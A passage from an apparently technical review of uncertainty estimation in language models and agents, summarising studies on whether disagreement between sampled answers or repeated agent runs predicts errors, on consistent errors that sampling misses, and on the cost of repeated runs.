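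Agreement did score higher than stated confidence in a few subjects. On law questions, with eight samples, it scored 0.67 and stated confidence scored 0.59. But for the one model that Del and colleagues ran with both long and short reasoning, agreement was a much weaker signal when the reasoning was long. All three models are mid-sized, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models of late 2026 may behave differently. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True), another way of asking a model how confident it is, seemed to improve with model size. A recent review, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), also concludes that combining sampling with stated confidence can reduce overconfidence.

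### Disagreement without error

Sampled answers can also differ when none of them is wrong. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example of an ambiguous question, "Who won the championship in 2024?" Ten samples might name the champions of five different sports, all correctly. A clear question, such as "Name a river in Africa", can also have several right answers. Sometimes the grouping step separates answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave the full date while others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

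Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from the question or the data, and epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that more training data can reduce only the epistemic kind. The remedies also differ for an operator. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, whereas an agent that doesn't know the answer should look it up or abstain.

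*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes a way to separate disagreement caused by an ambiguous question from disagreement caused by the model's ignorance, which is to generate several clarified versions of the question and see how the answers vary. The entropy of all the pooled answers equals the average entropy within each version plus a remainder that comes from differences between versions. Suppose half of the clarified versions ask about the men's championship and half about the women's. If the model always answers A for the men's and B for the women's, the pooled entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the entropy within each version is 0, so all of the disagreement is due to ambiguity. If the model instead gives A and B equally often on every version, the pooled entropy is still 0.69, but so is the entropy within each version, which suggests ignorance.

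This calculation would misjudge the question about African rivers, counting the variety of right answers as ignorance because no clarification is missing. Another objection, raised in *From Answers to Interpretations*, is that the answers depend on what the model knows, so ignorance can affect the estimate of ambiguity. The paper's method generates possible interpretations of the question and measures their spread without answering them. It detects ambiguous questions better than earlier methods, but its average AUROC is only 0.63.

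Disagreement is a better warning of mistakes when combined with information about whether the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding an ambiguity signal to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. However, the method requires training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

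### Does post-training narrow the spread?

A base model has only learned to predict the next token of a text. Developers then post-train it to make it a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the training texts are examples of good replies. Other methods train it to favour some replies over others. These include direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which uses a reward.

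In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement between answers matches accuracy. They ran more than 650 experiments on the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 50 samples per question. Agreement is calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of samples give it. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident, meaning that their samples agreed more often than they were right. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO was poorly calibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning did better.

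Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. If a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability. Ordinary training therefore tends to remove such mismatches, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't reward that correction. The explanation also depends on the model being able to predict its own answer before it starts writing, which it often can't do if it has to reason first. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were badly calibrated, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right even when only a modest share of samples gave it.

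Agreement scores can become less calibrated without becoming worse at detecting mistakes. If post-training raised every agreement score but left the questions in the same order, AUROC would not change. Detection does fail when all the samples agree on many questions, because those questions get the same score and can't be ranked against each other.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the post-trained version. In a separate model family, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO, which again suggests that DPO causes most of the narrowing in answers.

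The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on how the answers are grouped. Post-trained Mistral-7B had a share of 1.0%, and Tulu-3, which was trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning, had 0.5%. Both figures come from a crude method that groups answers by comparing pairs of letters. On the full set of 790 questions, that method put all ten answers in one group for 40% of questions, while a method based on similarity of meaning did so for 79%. Liu also tested only compressed versions of small models. Semantic entropy barely beat guessing in these tests, with an AUROC of about 0.51, but TruthfulQA is a particularly hard test for it because misconceptions learned from training data are among the errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude.

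Semantic entropy still averaged 0.790 on their own chat models, all of which had been through post-training. Agreement also remained informative in Del and colleagues' three reasoning models, although reinforcement learning had shaped all of them, either directly or through the examples they learned from. Ordinary post-training therefore seems to weaken the signal without destroying it, though the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Training that directly rewards a model for matching the majority of its own samples could make its answers vary even less.

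## Does disagreement between whole runs predict that an agent will fail?

An agent is more likely to fail at a task when its runs of that task disagree, but disagreement is about as imperfect a predictor here as it is for single answers. Typical AUROC values are between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating a whole run also takes more compute than repeating a single answer, and is sometimes dangerous.

### Ten attempts at 200 questions

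Mehta tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages. For each question, the agent had ten passages, eight of them irrelevant. It could search titles by keyword, retrieve a passage, or finish with an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it.

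Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. All four models were right more often on consistent questions.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Consistent | Inconsistent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
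| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

The AUROC column shows how well disagreement predicts that the most common answer is wrong. The measure of disagreement is the number of different action sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the other three models. Flagging the questions on which Gemini followed more than four different sequences caught 54% of its failures, and 72% of the flagged questions were failures. For Claude, only 24% of flagged questions were failures, compared with about 17% of all questions.

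Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 72% of the questions where its runs diverged early and 86% of those where they diverged late. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. But agreement at the second step predicted whether the majority answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, so comparing the first two steps can't replace finishing the runs.

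Mehta also ran the four models on 50 coding issues. The models ranked in the same order by how much their run lengths varied, but too few issues had grades to test whether disagreement predicted failure there.

### Why abstaining works better than voting

An operator who has several answers to a question can take a majority vote, as in self-consistency, or filter. Filtering is a form of selective prediction, in which a system acts only when a confidence signal passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of tasks on which the system acts.

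Voting across three runs raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Llama, 0.7 for Claude, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini. These gains are much smaller than those Wang and colleagues got on maths problems. If Llama had the same chance p = 0.736 of being right on every question, a majority of three runs would have been right at least p²(3 − 2p), or 83%, of the time. The actual figure was 75.6%, because many of Llama's mistakes fell on questions that it got wrong repeatedly. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong search commits an agent to a wrong path.

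Filtering can help even when voting doesn't, because it only requires detecting a doubtful answer, not replacing it with a right one. When Mehta accepted an answer only if all three runs gave it, accuracy on the accepted questions was 87.2% for Llama (54% coverage), 87.8% for Claude (62%) and 88.1% for GPT-5 (55%), but only 73.4% for Gemini (65%). The table below applies these figures to 100 questions. The "withheld" columns show how a single run would have done on the questions that the filter rejects.

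| Model | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Withheld, right | Withheld, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.9 | 6.9 | 26.7 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3 | 7.5 | 27.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 31.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | 17.2 | 24.7 | 10.6 |

The filter stops about three quarters of Llama's mistakes but also withholds more than a third of its right answers. For the other three models, about 70% of the withheld answers would have been right. The filter is therefore worth using only if a wrong answer is much worse than having a person handle a withheld question.

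For Gemini, the filter is hardly better than rejecting questions at random. It withholds 35% of the questions and stops 38% of the mistakes. Mehta attributes this to a high rate of consistent but wrong behaviour, but Gemini followed at most two sequences to a wrong majority answer on 9% of questions, the same share as GPT-5 and a lower one than Claude. Gemini differed from the other models in how often three runs agreed on a wrong answer, which happened on 17% of questions, compared with about 7% for the others. In about half of those cases, Gemini must have followed three or more different sequences.

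Comparing routes would have worked better for Gemini. It was right on 86.5% of the questions on which it took at most two routes, and these were 61% of all questions. But identifying them required ten runs per question, and an operator would have had to know in advance that routes were the better signal for this model. Mehta also sampled Gemini differently from the other models, changing a second sampling setting because Gemini initially repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs.

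Requiring more runs to agree improves accuracy only a little, as we would expect if some mistakes repeat on every run. When the requirement rose from three matching answers to five, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.2% and its coverage fell from 55% to 48%.

Mehta also tuned the agreement threshold on graded questions and got about the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage. An operator can therefore rank questions by agreement without grades. But agreement is not an estimate of accuracy, since the two differed by an average of 9 to 17 percentage points depending on the model.

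### How much of this is task difficulty?

Hard questions could cause both the disagreement and the mistakes. To check this, Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models, then compared consistent and inconsistent questions of similar difficulty. The gaps in accuracy shrank. On the 132 easy questions, they were 16.5 points for Gemini (down from 45.3 overall), 11.2 for Llama (from 17.6), 6.8 for GPT-5 (from 32.8) and −0.5 for Claude (from 26.1).

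On the 36 hard questions, three of the four models were less accurate when they were consistent, partly because of the grading. One annotator judged that about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong on these questions were right but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". With a more lenient score based on shared words, all four models scored 9 to 16 points higher when they were consistent.

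The partial correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy, which removes the effect of difficulty, was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta suggests that Claude was consistent and right so often that little variation was left to explain. The adjustment may also be too strong, because each model's own accuracy is part of the difficulty estimate.

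The AUROC values are probably somewhat too high, because Mehta tried several signals on the same questions and reported the best one for each model. They are also imprecise. Claude's majority answer was wrong on only about 33 questions, so a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.73 around its AUROC of 0.62.

Confounding by difficulty matters less to an operator who only wants an alarm, since a signal that identifies hard questions still identifies likely failures. It does matter to someone who wants to know whether repeated runs provide more information than a quick estimate of difficulty, and to a developer who hopes that making an agent more consistent will make it more accurate.

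Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, controlled for difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 realistic tasks in applications such as calendars and spreadsheets. Each of 22 models had attempted each task three times. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's score was the number of tools it shared with the list, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the list combined. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs in the same pairing. They scored higher in about 60% of pairings, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

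Variation in tools is therefore associated with failure even when the model and the task are the same, but the association is weak. Lee argues that straying from the usual tools causes failure. Failure may instead cause the variation, because a run that has already gone wrong may never reach the tools needed at the end. The gap was indistinguishable from zero halfway through the runs and largest at the end, which is consistent with either explanation. The comparison also provides no information about the 65% of pairings in which all three runs failed.

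The late gap is hard to reconcile with Mehta's account of an early wrong search. But both could be true of different tasks, since HotpotQA runs lasted about five steps and Toolathlon runs lasted about 20 rounds of tool calls.

### Different tools or different arguments

Yagubyan tested whether variation in the tools an agent calls predicts failure better than variation in the arguments it passes to them. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. In one task, the agent had to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved to 3pm.

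Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Both were lower on deliberately vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", at 0.79 and 0.52. Overall, 77% of runs were correct. Yagubyan found that agents were correct 90.2% of the time on model-task pairs with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time on the rest. Argument consistency had no clear relationship with correctness (r = 0.12, p = 0.31).

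The first result is partly circular, because a run had to call every required tool to count as correct. If five of ten runs skip the contact lookup and email Alice directly, they lower the tool-sequence similarity and also count as failures, even if the email reaches her. The circularity is only partial because an agent that skipped the lookup every time would have a similarity of 1 and still fail, and extra or reordered calls can lower the similarity without making a run incorrect.

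The scoring also affects the second result. It checked a few key arguments, such as the recipient and the date, and often accepted any text that matched a loose pattern, so most variation in search queries and message wording could not count as a mistake. Arguments matter more when they include an amount of money. In the kettle example, the $40 and $60 refunds came from the same tool with different arguments. Yagubyan's finding supports ignoring differences in phrasing, but not every difference in arguments.

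Yagubyan also found that when runs differed, 60% of the time they first did so in the first two steps, and recommends checking only those steps in production. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so most differences had to occur early. Mehta's near-chance results for second-step agreement also cast doubt on whether this check would catch most failures.

### Tests on other agents

The closest thing to a replication is *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, which tests five models on four sets of tasks. Three sets come from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and involve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The fourth comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and tests multi-step tool use. For each task, the agent made one run at temperature zero and three more at 0.7. The paper tries to predict whether the first run succeeded from how closely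 the other three resembled it.

One measure compares the sets of tools that two runs use, ignoring arguments, order and repetition. It predicted success on the shop's tasks with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.74 for all five models. The benchmark grades those tasks mainly by the final state of the database, not by a list of required tools. An agent still can't reach the right final state without the tools that change the database, but it can skip a lookup without penalty. The result is therefore better evidence than Yagubyan's that variation in which tools an agent uses predicts failure.

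Another measure uses a separate language model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. Its AUROC was as high as 0.87 for one model on the airline tasks but only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks. GPT-4o-mini solved only 11% of those, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another.

Across all 20 pairings of model and task set, comparing actions gave an average AUROC of 0.705 and judging outcomes gave 0.686. The first average uses the best of several measures in each pairing, so it is somewhat inflated, like Mehta's figures. Most individual values have a margin of error of at least 0.1. No method was reliable for every model and task set.

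*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) doesn't test whether disagreement predicts failure, but its results are still informative. Gupta ran agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o twice on each version of some simple booking and support tasks. On the travel tasks, without simulated tool failures, one agent succeeded in 87.5% of runs, and both runs succeeded in 75% of pairs. Both runs therefore failed in 1 − 2 × 0.875 + 0.75 = 0% of pairs. The same calculation gives zero for the support and shopping tasks, and the agent never failed at scheduling. Every failed run was thus paired with a successful one, so a second run would have exposed every failure. But there were only about five easy tasks in each domain, so this shows only that consistent errors can be rare in some settings.

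None of these studies tests the leading commercial models of late 2026. The newer models in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5-9B, have publicly available weights. Their results on the shop's tasks were similar to those of the older models, so they don't suggest that the signal is disappearing.

### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Mehta found that agreement between runs predicted failure better than an agent's stated confidence, although asking for confidence takes much less compute than running the agent again. The test used 100 questions with five runs each, and the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama. Stated confidence scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Combining the two signals did not improve on agreement alone, whereas Del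 and colleagues found that combining them helped with single answers.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found nearly the opposite on long research tasks. Their agents searched the web for obscure facts (BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh) and answered expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam), rating their confidence at every step. Across five models and the three benchmarks, the final rating had an average AUROC of 0.85. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also calculated semantic entropy over eight runs of each task.

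| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-122B, stated | Qwen3.5-122B, eight runs | GLM-4.7, stated | GLM-4.7, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0.904 | 0.838 | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 0.864 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.823 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.744 | 0.822 |

Stated confidence was better on both web-search benchmarks, and agreement was better on the expert questions. The confidence ratings were useful for ranking answers even though they were far too high. In long runs, the average final rating was 65%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded.

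Results differ between studies partly because of when the agent is asked for a rating. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, averaged the agent's ratings over all its turns on τ²-bench and got AUROC values of only 0.52 to 0.69. Li and colleagues found that the final rating worked better than any average, because early ratings often referred to a line of search the agent later dropped. In 87% of BrowseComp runs, the agent explicitly changed direction at least once.

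Timing can't explain Mehta's low scores, since those ratings also came at the end of the run. The type of task may matter more. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested the same five models on different tasks and asked each model to judge whether its completed runs had succeeded. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on the function-calling tasks, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. One possible reason is that an agent looking for an obscure fact can check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, while an airline agent that has misread a policy has no such check. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, which tested four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

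No signal is best in every setting, so an operator choosing one for a particular agent has to grade a sample of that agent's own tasks.

### What repeated runs cost

Running an agent three times on HotpotQA cost between $0.03 and $0.15 per question, depending on the model. Mehta's filter rejected between 35% and 46% of questions, so each accepted answer took about five runs. An operator can reduce the cost by skipping the third run whenever the first two disagree.

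Repeated runs cost more when tasks are longer. The agents in Li and colleagues' study averaged 14 to 32 steps per task, depending on the benchmark, and could make up to 80 tool calls. Oh and colleagues consider repeated sampling infeasible for long tasks and did not test it. But the price of the model can matter more than the number of runs. Gupta found that GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same tasks and was about equally reliable, so ten runs of Gemini would have cost about an eighth as much as one run of GPT-4o.

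Another way to save money is to repeat only the runs that end with low confidence. Li and colleagues tested a method that restarts a task when the agent's final confidence is below 90% and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this method was more accurate than making the agent stop and reconsider mid-run.

Repetition also takes time, although if the runs happen in parallel, the operator waits only for the slowest. Parallel runs aren't possible when the agent is talking to a real customer, who can't have the same conversation three times. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, a language model played the customer and could reply differently in each run, so some of the measured disagreement came from the simulated customer rather than the agent.

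The most serious obstacle is that some actions can't be repeated safely. Three real runs of Yagubyan's email task would send Alice three emails, and three real runs of the kettle task could pay three refunds. These experiments avoided this by using simulated tools, resettable databases or web searches that change nothing. An operator could do the same by running the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the environment in which its actions have no outside effects, and then carrying out only one run for real. But a sandbox can't reproduce how a customer or a bank would respond, and building an accurate copy of a company's systems may cost more than the extra runs.

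Without a sandbox, an operator needs a warning before the agent does something irreversible. Disagreement between complete runs comes too late, because the first run has already acted. The operator can instead sample only the next action several times and compare the samples, but their disagreement is a weak predictor of failure. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested this with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, keeping the conversation fixed, and reported an AUROC of at most 0.59.

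Stated confidence may give an earlier warning in some settings. Halfway through a run, no signal that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 on the research tasks, but stated confidence reached 0.66 to 0.78 on command-line tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands can change files, which makes early mistakes harder to undo, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without consequence.

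## How often are models and agents wrong in the same way every time?

Comparing runs can't reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time. Such consistent errors affected at most 10% of questions on HotpotQA, but they can be much more common on harder tasks. GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on more than a quarter of the questions in a graduate-level science test, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at more than a third of the tasks in a coding test. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies differ in how similar wrong outcomes must be to count as consistent.

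### Consistent errors in single answers

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They used a strict definition, counting a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error only if all 15 samples meant the same thing as the first, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

One study counted self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and inconsistent errors, where its answers vary. It tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

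Tan and colleagues then tested how well four kinds of detector separate wrong answers from right ones. They built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, which were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
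| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probes in the table learned from graded answers to questions in the same dataset.

Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, so its collapse as a detector follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which 15 samples agreed, then computed the entropy of ten samples at the same temperature. Nearly all of these errors must have an entropy close to 0. Right answers can't have much lower entropy, and some have higher, so we should expect an AUROC at or below 0.5. The other three detectors also got worse,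 which is more informative because none of them compares samples. When a model is consistently wrong, even its hidden states look more like those of a model that is right.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often strong agreement goes with a wrong answer. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On one question set, GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Accepting only answers with that much agreement would have raised accuracy only from 48% to 52%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the same filter raised accuracy from 58% to 72%.

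GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for every participant who tried them. Confidently wrong means that at least 80% of samples agreed and at most 30% were right. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted across some rewording. However, an average of only 2.5 participants tried each question under each condition, and Ding notes that a few questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. In a smaller check on newer models, with ten samples on each of 48 questions, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, as were 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

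### Coding agents that fail every time

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects. The agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the project's tests determine whether it works. Mehta calls a task a silent semantic failure if the agent submits a patch in all five runs and every patch fails. Checking only whether the agent had finished would not reveal these failures.

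| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed | Silent failures, of 50 tasks | Share of failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

The last column shows how many of a model's failing runs came from silent failures. GPT-5 failed silently on 19 tasks, which account for 95 of its 139 failing runs, or 68%. Gemini's share is low because it often ended a run without a patch, which an operator can easily notice. One such failure was as consistent as a silent one, with Gemini repeating the same search and read commands on all five runs until it reached the 250-step limit.

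A silent failure is a broader category than a self-consistent error, because five failing patches could contain five different mistakes. If they did, an operator who compared the patches, rather than just checking that they existed, would have a warning. Mehta argues that the patches mostly repeat one mistake, since they share far more text than patches for different tasks do. For GPT-5, the textual overlap was 0.27 between patches for the same silently failed task and 0.01 for different tasks.

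This comparison can't show that the mistakes are the same, because any two patches for one task are likely to edit the same file and mention the same functions, even if they rest on different ideas. A better baseline is the average similarity between a model's patches for the same task, across all tasks, including those it solved. The study reports this as 0.29 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Llama 4, 0.42 for Gemini and 0.13 for Claude. These figures appear to use the same measure as those for silent failures. If they do, patches from silent failures were slightly less similar than average for GPT-5 (0.27), Llama 4 (0.26) and Gemini (0.39), and more similar only for Claude (0.18).

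Mehta also reports that patches for silent failures were more alike than patches for tasks that the agent never passed and submitted on only some runs. But GPT-5 had no tasks of the second kind, and Llama 4 had at most three, because it failed to submit on only three runs.

Text overlap may also miss a shared mistake, because two programmers can implement the same bad idea in different code. The most convincing evidence of a shared mistake is a single case from Astropy, an astronomy library. The library was silently converting one kind of table column to another, and the correct fix was to delete the four lines that did so. Claude interpreted the issue as a request to warn users about a future change while keeping the current behaviour. It spent 30 to 50 steps per run on the warning and failed all five times. GPT-5 also made this error on every run, in about seven steps. We don't know how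 many of the other silent failures are like this one.

The kinds of consistency that Mehta measured were nearly unrelated, so an easier check, such as whether the runs take a similar number of steps, would be a poor substitute for comparing patches. Across the 200 pairs of model and task, variation in the number of steps had a correlation of 0.14 with variation in the commands and a slightly negative correlation with variation in the patches. Of the four models, Claude had the most consistent step counts but the least similar patches. Silent failures tended to have shorter runs, but the correlation was weak (−0.26).

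Prompts did not help much either. When Mehta told agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing, the pass rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. When told to write a failing test first, GPT-5 passed 44.0% of runs. That instruction cut silent failures from 19 tasks to 16, and it helped in three projects but hurt in the two with more complex tests. If an agent has misread an issue, its stated understanding and its test may well contain the same mistake.

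In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug in advance and then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing. Each of the four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, but the test covered only ten tasks. Being asked to fix a bug may lead the agent to take the same unnecessary action in every run.

### Why the same mistake recurs

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they do not settle the cause. Later studies have tested some narrower explanations.

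Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026) tested whether a stable preference for one wrong answer to each question is enough to explain agreement on wrong answers. They used Ding's GPT-4.1 data, in which several participants had each drawn a batch of samples for the same question. For each batch, they estimated from the other batches how often the model picks each answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on problems from AIME, a maths competition. For five open Qwen and Gemma models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

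The remainder for GPT-4.1 may just reflect differences between the participants' prompts, because a simulation in which preferences varied between batches more than accounted for it. So most consistent errors in this data seem to come from tasks like the trap tasks in the hundred-task example. The analysis doesn't explain why models favor the wrong answer on these tasks.

On multiple-choice tests, models choose an option partly because of its position. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although it held a quarter of the right answers. Shuffling the options between samples would turn some of these consistent errors into visible disagreement.

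Reasoning before answering can also make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Switching modes doesn't change a model's parameters, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. The score is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers and four are identical, 6 of the 10 pairs match, so the score is 0.6.

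Reasoning raised this score in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On GPQA, the larger model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.74. Reasoning also let the models solve more problems, so the score might have risen only because the problems they still missed were different. But when Althoubi kept only problems that the model missed at least twice both with and without reasoning, the score still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

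The gain in accuracy probably matters more to an operator. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement became slightly worse at detecting mistakes but was still good at it. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger.

Misreading the task is a plausible reason for a coding agent to fail in the same way every time. In *SWE-Compass* (2025), a language model that reviewed failed runs attributed 30–34% of them to misinterpreted requirements and only 5–8% to gaps in technical knowledge. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that in 64–69% of failures by GPT-5 and several Qwen models, the agent edited the right functions but wrote an incorrect patch. In those cases, the agent went wrong in deciding what to change or in writing the change. Neither result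 shows that the same agent would repeat its mistake on another run.

A misconception may also affect more than one question. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying a concept more uniformly across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. Such a model's answers to related questions could therefore agree without being independent evidence that they are correct.

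### Does a second model make the same mistake?

A different model may not share the misconception. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. That is encouraging, but it is one pair of models, and Llama was much larger than Qwen. The criterion was also strict, since it did not count questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer most of the time but not every time.

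Their remedy, the cross-model probe, uses a second model as a verifier. The verifier processes the question and the first model's answer without generating an answer of its own, and a probe uses its hidden states to give the first model's answer an error score. The final score is a weighted average of this score and one from a probe on the first model. Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other dataset. The method takes only one pass through the verifier, but it requires graded answers for training and access to the verifier's hidden states.

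The verifier may help because it is stronger rather than because it comes from a different model family. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.869, almost as high as the 0.874 for a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The coding study points to much more overlap. GPT-5 failed silently on 19 of the 50 tasks and Llama 4 on 33. The Jaccard index of these two sets, which is the number of tasks in both divided by the number in either, was 0.49. The sets must therefore share 17 tasks, so Llama 4 also failed silently on all but two of GPT-5's. Part of this overlap is due to Llama 4 failing on so many tasks, since we would expect the two models to share 12 or 13 by chance.

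A better agent would have been a more useful check. Claude had only seven silent failures, so on at least 12 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures, Claude either produced a working patch or failed to submit a patch at least once. But eight of the 50 tasks were never solved by any model. The Jaccard index counts only which tasks failed, not whether the patches contained the same mistake, so it doesn't contradict the 9.6% figure.

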